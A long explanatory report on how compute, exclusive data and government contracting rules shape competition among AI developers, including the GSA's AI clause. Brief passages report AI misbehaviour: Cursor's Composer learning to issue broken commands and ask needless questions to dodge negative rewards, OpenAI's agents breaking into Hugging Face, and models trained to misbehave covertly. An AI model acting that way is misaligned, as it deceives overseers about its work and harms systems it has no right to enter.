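OpenAI and Anthropic obtained much of their early compute by giving cloud companies a stake in their business. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection agency, ordered the companies involved to answer questions about these deals. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers the results. Public reports at the time put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

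The cloud company gives the developer cash, discounted compute and access to customers through its own platform and products. It may also lend engineers or design chips around the developer's models. In return, it gets significant equity and a share of revenue. Some agreements also give it exclusivity, board seats or a right to be consulted.

The investor also gets much of its cash back, because the contracts require the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The FTC's staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must return $3 billion of it in cloud fees. The investor then holds $4 billion of shares for $1 billion in cash, plus whatever the computing costs to provide. If the developer fails, the investor loses much less than $4 billion.

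These spending promises and exclusivity make it expensive to change supplier. Switching also takes engineering work, because engineers who have tuned their software to one company's chips have to redo some of that work for another's. The cloud company also learns a lot about its partner's finances, model development and customer usage. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build their own models, and FTC staff warned that they might use this information to compete with their partners.

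The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal. They anonymised or combined many of the deals' terms to protect trade secrets, so readers can't always tell which deal contains which term. Their confidential evidence ends in September 2024, and the deals have changed substantially since then.

Exclusivity has weakened most. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI now also has contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic expanded its deals with Amazon and Google in April 2026 and added CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company. It then agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic also planned to buy many of Google's TPU chips, which would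 let it avoid renting them but still leave it dependent on Google's designs.

The spending commitments have grown much larger. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion, nearly 14 times what Amazon had invested in it at the time of the FTC's report. A developer with several suppliers can bargain harder over its next contract, but it still owes money on its existing ones, and if its revenue falls short of expectations, these commitments are much like debt.

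Cloud companies also keep control of some of the chips that run their partners' models, so a developer may be unable to move those chips to research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, when a cloud company sells Claude on its own platform, Anthropic books all the revenue, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share of the income. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 per cent of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute.

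### Export controls

A Chinese developer with money and a willing seller still needs the US government's permission to buy the most powerful AI chips. Since October 2022, the Department of Commerce has required a licence to export them to China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, make with American technology. Other controls restrict the memory and manufacturing tools that Chinese companies need to make chips themselves.

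The US government has since loosened its rules on selling chips, although in autumn 2026 it tightened the rules on renting them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its older H200 chip to China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the new rule could permit up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so that is roughly a million H100 equivalents. The estimate is an upper limit, and China may have received far fewer.

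ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including chips it uses remotely in other countries. Adding a million H200s would increase China's compute by more than a third. ChinaTalk calculated the total both by counting chips and by estimating how much compute Chinese models need, and the two results nearly matched. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

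Smuggling is a large part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

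China's own chips don't yet make up for the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. So the controls restrict supply, even with leaks. ChinaTalk's total for all the compute in China is only about 1.6 times what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

### Public compute

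Governments also own AI compute, but their share has shrunk. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and that companies' share of the total grew quickly while the share held by governments and universities fell.

The US National AI Research Resource, which has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives researchers time on government supercomputers and passes on computing credits that companies donate. In 2023, a federal task force proposed a full version costing $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent nearly four times that six-year total on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

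The European Commission's plan is more ambitious. In 2025 it proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", large data centres with public and private owners and about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to support them. If the chips were only as fast as H100s, one gigafactory would have about 6 per cent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and all five would have 29 per cent. Newer chips would raise those figures, but OpenAI will also add compute while Europe builds. Britain already runs Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as H100s. That is about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's total, and many research groups share it.

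### Does compute decide who leads?

AI companies usually keep secret how much compute they use to train their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

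The two claims are easier to reconcile given how small 10²⁶ operations is for a leading company. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Whose chips | H100 equivalents | Days to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 530 |
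| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 or more | 29 or fewer |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 2.4 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.7 |
| All of China (ChinaTalk's estimate) | 2.8 million | 1.0 |

Nobody would put a whole fleet on one job, so the figures in days only indicate scale. But a single gigafactory could do a training run of this size in a month if its staff knew what to run. Finding that out takes experiments, most of which fail, and a count of the operations used to train one finished model doesn't include them. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and much less to the final training runs.

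A final training run also takes chips away from other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Epoch AI analyst Josh You called that idea "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

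Research compute may also explain part of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by AI. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent, because the extra researchers have too few chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more research compute to match, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentive to buy more compute, which is weaker evidence than a record of its purchases. METR's finding that training compute had not grown unusually fast doesn't refute the argument, because research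 compute also includes the compute used for experiments.

Kaplan's figure also has limits. "Most" Claude models includes small, cheap ones, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the statement would still be true if the largest, Mythos and Fable, had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's other evidence is about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a worse capability score, 137 against 149. These comparisons show how much post-training can add, but post-training also uses compute. OpenAI attributes its unusually fast pretraining gains in 2026 mainly to long-term investment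 in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Among companies with roughly a million H100s' worth of chips, the one with the most does not reliably have the best model. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, yet by November 2026 it had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that could afford to build a cutting-edge model and judged that three of them, including Meta, were getting little for their money. That now seems a little harsh on Meta, whose models had overtaken Moonshot's by late November.

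Chinese developers have far less computing power than the American leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work through distillation, published methods and other channels. A shortage of chips therefore probably sets a developer back more than its present lag suggests, because copying makes up some of the difference. Whoever controls chips can keep most developers away from the frontier, but has much less power to choose the winner among those already there.

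Kaplan's disclosure is awkward for governments that decide which models to regulate by the size of their training runs. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models. He said that relying on it had left the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

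## Does exclusive data make a company's AI better?

Two companies with the same number of chips can still train very different models if one has data that the other can't get. There is fairly good evidence that exclusive data improves AI for narrow jobs such as recognising faces or editing code. The evidence for general-purpose models is much weaker, partly because developers keep their training data secret.

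### Who holds the data?

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Can a rival get a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can copy web pages | Usually, unless websites block its crawlers |
| Licensed archives, such as newspapers and medical journals | Publishers | Often, from the same publisher or a similar one, unless the licence is exclusive |
| Records of users' interactions | The company that runs the product | Partly, from its own users, paid testers or artificial tasks |
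| Scientific measurements | Laboratories, hospitals and drug companies, though many results are public | Yes if they are public, otherwise only by repeating the work |
| Government and classified records | Police forces, health services, intelligence agencies | Rarely |

Data gives a company an advantage only while its rivals lack both the data and an adequate substitute. Specialised data can come from public sources that rivals can also use. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes a collection of German medical text that researchers filtered from FineWeb2, a public set of web pages. After they trained small models further on this text, one model family's win rate against a general model more than three times as large rose about 3.5-fold.

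Data licences are often less exclusive than they look, because a publisher can license the same archive to several companies. In 2024 Reddit agreed to supply its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. Such deals can still shut out a start-up that can't afford the fee, but they give neither buyer an advantage over the other.

### How data gets into a model

Developers can use data in pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or retrieval. For reinforcement learning, they turn it into tasks with answers that a program can check. For example, developers can turn an old software bug into a task if they also have the tests that the repaired program passed. A model can then attempt the task thousands of times.

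With retrieval, the developer loses the benefit as soon as a publisher ends the licence. The other three routes change the model's weights, so the developer keeps the gain unless its contract says otherwise. But developers replace their models every few months and have to train each new one on the material again. A lasting advantage therefore requires keeping the data, or at least the tasks made from it.

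Whether a company keeps the benefit of its exclusive data also depends on who owns the model's weights. If a bank fine-tunes a rented model, the adapted copy may run only on the developer's service, in which case the bank loses it when it changes supplier.

Organisations with private data usually use it to fine-tune an existing model, because that is cheap. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), researchers at DatologyAI, a company that sells data-selection services, tested whether the same data would help more if it were also included in pretraining. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In some runs, up to 5 per cent of those tokens came from a specialised collection of music notation, mathematical proofs or chemistry. Each collection had only about 300 million tokens, so the model saw it many times. They then fine-tuned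 all the models on the same specialised material.

Early exposure, before fine-tuning, lowered the final loss on unseen specialised text by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry. Chemistry gained least, probably because the web already contains a lot of similar text. The reductions are small, but models without early exposure needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as much pretraining to do equally well. On proofs, the billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a model three times its size that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. A model trained only on specialised text soon starts to memorise it, and mixing in general text slows this.

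All these models were far smaller than frontier models, so the size of the effect may be different at the frontier. If the direction is the same, getting the most from private data requires control of pretraining, which few organisations have. A hospital, for example, would have to give its records to a large developer or accept a smaller gain.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's general abilities. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) reports that simple fine-tuning cut a Llama model's average score on ten general tests from 67.8 to 51.6 per cent. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, kept the score at 66.3 per cent.

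### What does another trillion tokens add?

The best-known formula for the value of more data comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the pretraining loss (lower is better), *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and *B* set how much loss comes from having too small a model and too little data, and *a* and *b* set how quickly those losses shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

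Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original numbers fitted it badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the paper made matters worse. The corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model of fixed size, only the last term changes when the developer adds data. It is 0.03158 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.03084 at 16 trillion, so the extra trillion lowers the loss by about 0.0007.

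| Change in training data | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens | 0.0190 |
| 15 trillion to 16 trillion | 0.0007 |
| 15 trillion to 30 trillion | 0.0071 |
| 15 trillion to an unlimited amount | 0.0316 |

A fall of 0.0007 in loss means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 0.07 per cent higher on average, in relative terms. The same trillion tokens would have reduced the loss 26 times as much for a developer that had only one trillion. So a company that already has most of the public web gains very little from buying more data of the same kind.

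The exact figure is much less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish. The original fit gives 0.0013 instead of 0.0007, and the models behind both fits were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount in the example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the original advice on balancing model size and data holds up well. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, warns that choices in training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and the alternative formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly fits better.

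The formula is also of little use for judging data of a kind the model has never seen, because it treats every token as equally useful and measures average loss on text much like the training text. Suppose laboratory reports make up one in 100,000 of the test tokens, and training on a hospital's archive cuts the model's loss on them from 3 to 2. The typical probability of the correct token in a report then rises from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, which a doctor might well notice. But the average loss across all test tokens falls by only 0.00001, about a seventieth of the gain from the extra trillion tokens of ordinary text.

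### Police video and commercial software in China

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied how exclusive data affected companies in China's facial-recognition industry. A firm that analyses video for the police gets footage it couldn't buy elsewhere. It may then use the footage, or an algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product such as software that follows shoppers around a store. One founder said in 2019 that "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us." But police work also occupies engineers who could be writing commercial software, so a contract might reduce a firm's commercial output.

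Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and matched them with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each firm's new programs and major upgrades in an official register, and used a language-processing model to sort the programs by intended customer.

Because stronger firms win more contracts, the economists compared only firms that had won police work. They classed a firm's first contract as data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median at the time, and as data-poor if it had fewer. In their sample, 387 firms started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-poor one.

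Their comparison, called a triple-difference design, uses differences between firms, between the periods before and after a contract, and between data-rich and data-poor contracts. In symbols,

yᵢₜ = Σ β1ₖ Tₖᵢₜ Dataᵢ + Σ β2ₖ Tₖᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here *yᵢₜ* is the total number of commercial programs that firm *i* has released by half-year *t*. *Tₖᵢₜ* is 1 if the firm is *k* half-years from its first contract (negative *k* means before it) and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over *k*. *Dataᵢ* is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if not. The term *αₜ* accounts for events that affect the whole industry, *γᵢ* for permanent differences between firms, and *εᵢₜ* for the remaining variation. The *β2* values trace a firm's output around a data-poor contract. The economists were interested in the *β1* values, which give the extra output around a data-rich contract.

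A data-rich contract led to about one extra commercial program after a year and 1.9 after three years, about 20 per cent above the level before the contract. Based on the standard error, the 95 per cent range for the three-year estimate is roughly 0.8 to 2.9 programs. The rise was uneven, and the estimate fell to 0.5 at eighteen months. These firms also released 2.9 extra programs for government use over the three years, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

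Firms with data-poor contracts also released more commercial software after winning them, about 5.8 programs over three years. Some of that was probably ordinary growth, but it suggests that access to more footage explains only part of the increase among firms that won police contracts.

The winners of data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already released an average of 27 programs, compared with 21 for the others. These differences don't seriously undermine the comparison, because the two groups had followed similar growth trends before their contracts. The result also held after the economists accounted for the firms' earlier productivity, the value of the contracts, local incomes and the tasks involved. Leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a firm's home province, made little difference, which counts against political connections as the explanation. Reputation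 doesn't seem to explain the result either, because the effect also appeared in subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract.

Firms with data-rich contracts wrote more software for storing and moving data, so they may have learned from handling so much footage. Allowing for their earlier experience with such software barely changed the main result. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the footage, or the algorithms trained on it, helped directly.

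The economists couldn't see how much video each firm received, so they relied on the number of cameras. Their sorting model identified the intended customer correctly only 72 per cent of the time, although stricter settings gave the same result. They also counted programs, but a firm can release new programs without improving the underlying algorithm.

Even so, the study is good evidence that access to data can make companies commercially stronger, as well as going to companies that are already strong. The effect should carry over best to specialised systems where the government holds most of the data and the commercial task is close to the official one. Beraja and colleagues suggest satellite images and health records as examples. The effect also depends on a contract that lets the vendor reuse the data or the trained algorithm.

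One agency's records would rarely do much for a frontier language model's general ability, because the model learns from trillions of tokens on every subject. Exclusive data had a much better chance of helping in facial recognition, because a police camera network gave a firm a large supply of exactly the data it needed at a time when private data was no close substitute.

### Specialised models against general ones

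If specialist data gave a lasting advantage, specialised products should beat general-purpose models in their field. Some of the most direct tests of this come from medicine, and their results conflict.

Much of the dispute concerns OpenEvidence, a widely used American tool that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. Vera Health, a competitor, lists material from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* among the sources OpenEvidence cites. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general models did better on 1,000 test items.

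According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), peer reviewers objected that general models had probably trained on the answers to these public tests. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors and had doctors rate the replies without knowing which system wrote them. The general models still scored higher. A later preprint found the opposite, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the doctors who judged the answers.

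A Chinese team's results fall in between. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 items. Two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, came first and second, scoring 0.563 and 0.449 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moonshot's general-purpose Kimi K3 scored 0.446, almost the same as OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence ranked first on real laboratory reports but seventh on standardised cases.

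All ten systems answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines correctly, so knowing the guidelines no longer distinguishes a medical product from other systems, at least on this test. The systems differed in how well they applied that knowledge to a patient, and the best score on the real reports was only 0.447. Zhao and colleagues warn that two products can't represent medical systems as a class. They also had to use OpenEvidence through its website, so they couldn't test it under the same conditions as the others.

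General models have also beaten specialised ones in other evaluations. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, doctors who didn't know which system they were rating preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and another specialised tool. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experiments, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0 per cent, while 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent.

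These comparisons don't show that specialist data is useless, because the models also differ in size, age and design. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives this caveat about its own results, in which most medical models failed to beat several general ones. Specialised models do better in comparisons that take size into account. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, beat two larger general models on 3,076 medical questions. But *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned Llama model understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it.

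A specialised model's advantage also depends on when it is tested. When researchers tested *GastroGPT*, a model customised for stomach and bowel medicine, experts rated it 8.3 out of 10 and the general models of the day between 5.6 and 7.8. General models have become much better since then. A specialised model has to improve just as fast to stay ahead, and its owner usually has much less compute than the companies that build general models.

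None of these comparisons isolates the value of an exclusive licence, which would require testing the same model with and without the archive on the same questions. A paediatrician told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence partly because its layout suits clinicians and it gives references. A competitor could copy both features without licensing any journals.

### What users teach a model

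User data is harder to copy than a page layout, and a company doesn't have to buy it from a publisher. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, sees which suggestions its customers accept or reject. It used these responses to train a new version of its code-completion model, which made 21 per cent fewer suggestions but had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. It gathers billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns customers' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights, and it can produce an updated model every five hours. According to a summary of the results on daily.dev, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are modest, but a rival with no users couldn't run the same process.

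Training a model on user reactions can also reinforce bad behavior. Composer learned to issue broken commands when a real attempt might earn a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. So in addition to logs, a company needs people who can notice such behavior and fix the reward.

Artificial tasks can replace some of the data from users. Cursor used 25 times as many of these tasks for Composer 2.5 as it did for Composer 2. One method removes a feature from a working program, has the model rebuild it, and checks the result with the program's own tests. Anyone with enough public code and compute can make tasks like these.

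Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 instead of pretraining a model from scratch. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* explains that the company continued pretraining with an emphasis on code and then used reinforcement learning. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. A company with an open-weight model, many users and a narrow goal can evidently get close to the frontier in its own field. This makes user data look more valuable than Vipra and Korinek judged it in 2023, at least for products whose users constantly reveal whether the answer was good.

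Cursor still needed chips. The company said in April 2026 that its training had been "bottlenecked by compute", according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Explores New AI Avenues With $60 Billion Cursor Deal* (2026). SpaceX, which had the chips, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. The price also covered a popular product, its customers and its staff, so it is a poor measure of what the data alone was worth. But the purchase gave one of the five American developers with the most compute an independent company's record of how programmers work. Cursor (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as an early result of what the two can build together.

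## What may companies do with government data?

Police contracts in China seem to have helped facial-recognition firms because the firms could reuse the footage, or the algorithms they trained on it, in commercial products. Whether an American company can do the same depends on the agency it deals with. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, forbids most reuse. The Department of Energy wants companies to help train scientific models on federal data, on terms it agrees with its partners. The Pentagon has planned to let AI companies train models on military secrets inside secure data centres.

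| | GSA clause | Genesis Mission (Department of Energy) | Pentagon plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see the data? | The contractor and its suppliers, as far as the contract requires | Partners that the department has vetted | Company staff only rarely, and with a security clearance |
| May a company train a model on it? | Only with express authorisation | Yes, if its agreement allows | Yes, in an accredited data centre |
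| Who owns the result? | The government owns custom versions, and the company keeps its base model | The agreement decides | The Pentagon keeps the data, but ownership of the trained model is unclear |
| Can the gain reach commercial products? | Not from the data itself, unless authorised | Yes, if the agreement allows | Probably only through what staff learn |

### The GSA's ban on training

The GSA released a first draft of its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026, a second in June and the final text on 28 September. The clause has applied to new GSA invitations to bid since 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before it finishes formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that contracting officers, who manage contracts, can also add such changes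 to existing contracts if the company gets something in return. The clause lasts until the GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, so its terms may still change. It covers only the GSA's own procurements, and other agencies can agree to different terms in contracts they write themselves.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined government data to include everything the government put into an AI system, such as prompts and documents, and nearly everything the system produced. A contractor could not use any of this data to improve a model for other customers, or to guide its advertising or business strategy, unless the contracting officer agreed in writing.

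The final text keeps the ban on training and the exception for authorised uses, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The clause also overrides a company's standard terms, so the company cannot rely on a user agreement that allows training on customers' chats.

A company can still train a model for the government. If an agency pays it to fine-tune a model on benefit claims, the fine-tuned version is a "custom development". The government owns it and the company can't sell it to anyone else, but the company keeps the base model.

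It is hardest to separate the government's data from what a company learns by serving the government. The June draft gave the government any intellectual property rights in improvements derived from its data. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final text exempts "general capability gains" if they do not derive from the data or reveal it. Suppose a company notices that its model misreads long tables at one agency. It could fix the fault with tables from elsewhere and sell the better model, but it could not train on the agency's own tables. However, an engineer who has seen those tables could imitate them, and that would be hard to prove.

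Usage records raise a similar problem. Cursor's experience suggests that a company can improve a model by watching how customers react to it, even without copying their files. The March draft treated logs as government data, except for technical measurements, such as processing times, that contained no "government usage context", a term it left undefined. The final text excludes logs and metadata from its definition of the system's outputs, but it also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, alone or together, how the government works or what it is doing in private. For example, a month of processing times might show that an office tripled its workload before a secret operation, even though a single one would reveal nothing.

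The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, proposed in July. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), she describes a tension between protecting sensitive information and avoiding rules that make the product worse or drive vendors away. She thinks the new definition clarifies the line but leaves a lot of work to do.

The clause also limits who can see the data. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, under which a company's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary and had to log each time. Under the final text, a company must keep the data separate from other customers' data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the data must also generally stay on agreed premises or in cloud services authorised by FedRAMP, a federal security programme. Firms that provide hosting,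 technical support or security may access the data only as far as the contract requires.

### Deletion and changing supplier

When a contract ends, the company must delete the government's data and any custom developments. Legal 500's list of what to delete includes fine-tuned weights, backups, search indexes and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of documents). The weights matter most, because a company that kept them would keep what its model had learned from the data.

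Deletion works only if the company kept the model it fine-tuned on government records separate from its main model. If it also trained its main model on the records, it would probably have to retrain that model to remove them reliably. An agency can't watch a company's training runs, so it relies on the company's account of what it deleted.

The clause makes it somewhat easier for an agency to change supplier. The March draft required tools to export chat histories, uploaded documents and knowledge bases in open formats, complete enough for another system to rebuild them. It also banned proprietary formats that made the government depend on one vendor. The final text still requires export in open or standard formats, but it narrows the ban to restrictions that "materially impair" a move to another vendor.

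Neither version lets the agency keep the base model after the contract ends. The government may own a fine-tuned model built on a closed one, but it can't run that model without the company that owns the base model. The company also deletes the fine-tuned weights when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. So an agency could pay for months of training and own the result, but be unable to use it. It can avoid this by agreeing on a handover before it signs, or by starting from an open-weight model that another supplier could run.

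### Which purchases does the clause cover?

The GSA narrowed the scope of the clause with each version. The March draft covered any contract for AI capabilities. The June draft covered contracts in which a large language model would process government data, with exceptions for common products such as word processors, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The final text applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It expressly includes document and productivity tools that meet this test.

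It doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own internal work, even if some government data passes through the chatbot. Other terms in the contract may still restrict that use.

The clause now covers only language models rather than AI in general, which leaves a larger gap. Software that only recognises faces in video or objects in satellite images now seems to fall outside it, even though such specialised systems probably gain more from one agency's records than language models do.

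### Open models

The March draft banned all foreign AI, including any component that a non-US company had developed. That would have excluded open-weight models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, even if an American contractor ran them on its own computers. The June draft replaced the ban with a preference for American models.

The June draft also required contractors to pass parts of the clause down to their suppliers, a practice called flowdown. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that these duties would reach model developers with no direct government contract. With open-weight models, there may be nobody to sign the contractor's terms, because anyone can download a model without contacting its developer. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the requirement unworkable for open-weight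 developers. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected that the draft might exclude open-source AI.

The GSA largely accepted this objection. Under the final text, contractors pass the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer that publishes a model but never sees the data does not have to agree to them.

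The final text treats models differently depending on how much their developers publish, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A "fully open model" is one whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all available for public inspection. An "open-weight model" has public weights, but its training code and data are not public. Contractors don't have to pass requirements about foreign ownership or control down to fully open models. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that this exception does not cover open-weight models.

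There is a reasonable case for this. If a developer had trained a model to behave badly in certain situations, an inspector with the training data and code would be more likely to discover it than one with only the weights. But most of the leading open models, including the Chinese ones, are only open-weight. It is also unclear how much the missing exception matters, because a developer that never handles government data doesn't meet the clause's definition of a subcontractor. The contractor must still favour American systems and disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request.

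### The Genesis Mission

The GSA treats training by companies as a risk to government data, whereas the Department of Energy treats it as a way to get more science out of the data. President Trump launched the department's Genesis Mission in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order directs the department to combine government supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI tools in one platform. Researchers will use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The order describes the federal datasets as the world's largest collection of their kind.

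Section 5(c) of the order gives the energy secretary four tasks for working with companies and other outsiders. The secretary must write standard agreements on joint research, data use and model sharing. The secretary must also set clear policies on who owns inventions, who may license and sell them, and how trade secrets are protected. These policies must cover discoveries from experiments directed by an AI system. The third task is to hold outsiders to uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity, and to the laws on secrecy, privacy and exports. The fourth is to set up procedures for vetting everyone who asks to use the platform.

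The order requires a company to have clearance but leaves later agreements to decide what the company may keep. It says partnerships should "maximize public benefit", but it neither requires the department to publish the resulting models nor forbids it to work with a single company. These four tasks have no deadlines, though several others in the order have deadlines of 30 to 270 days. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a start-up that the department turns away can't use it to demand access. The secretary must report on partnerships and commercial results every year, but only to the president.

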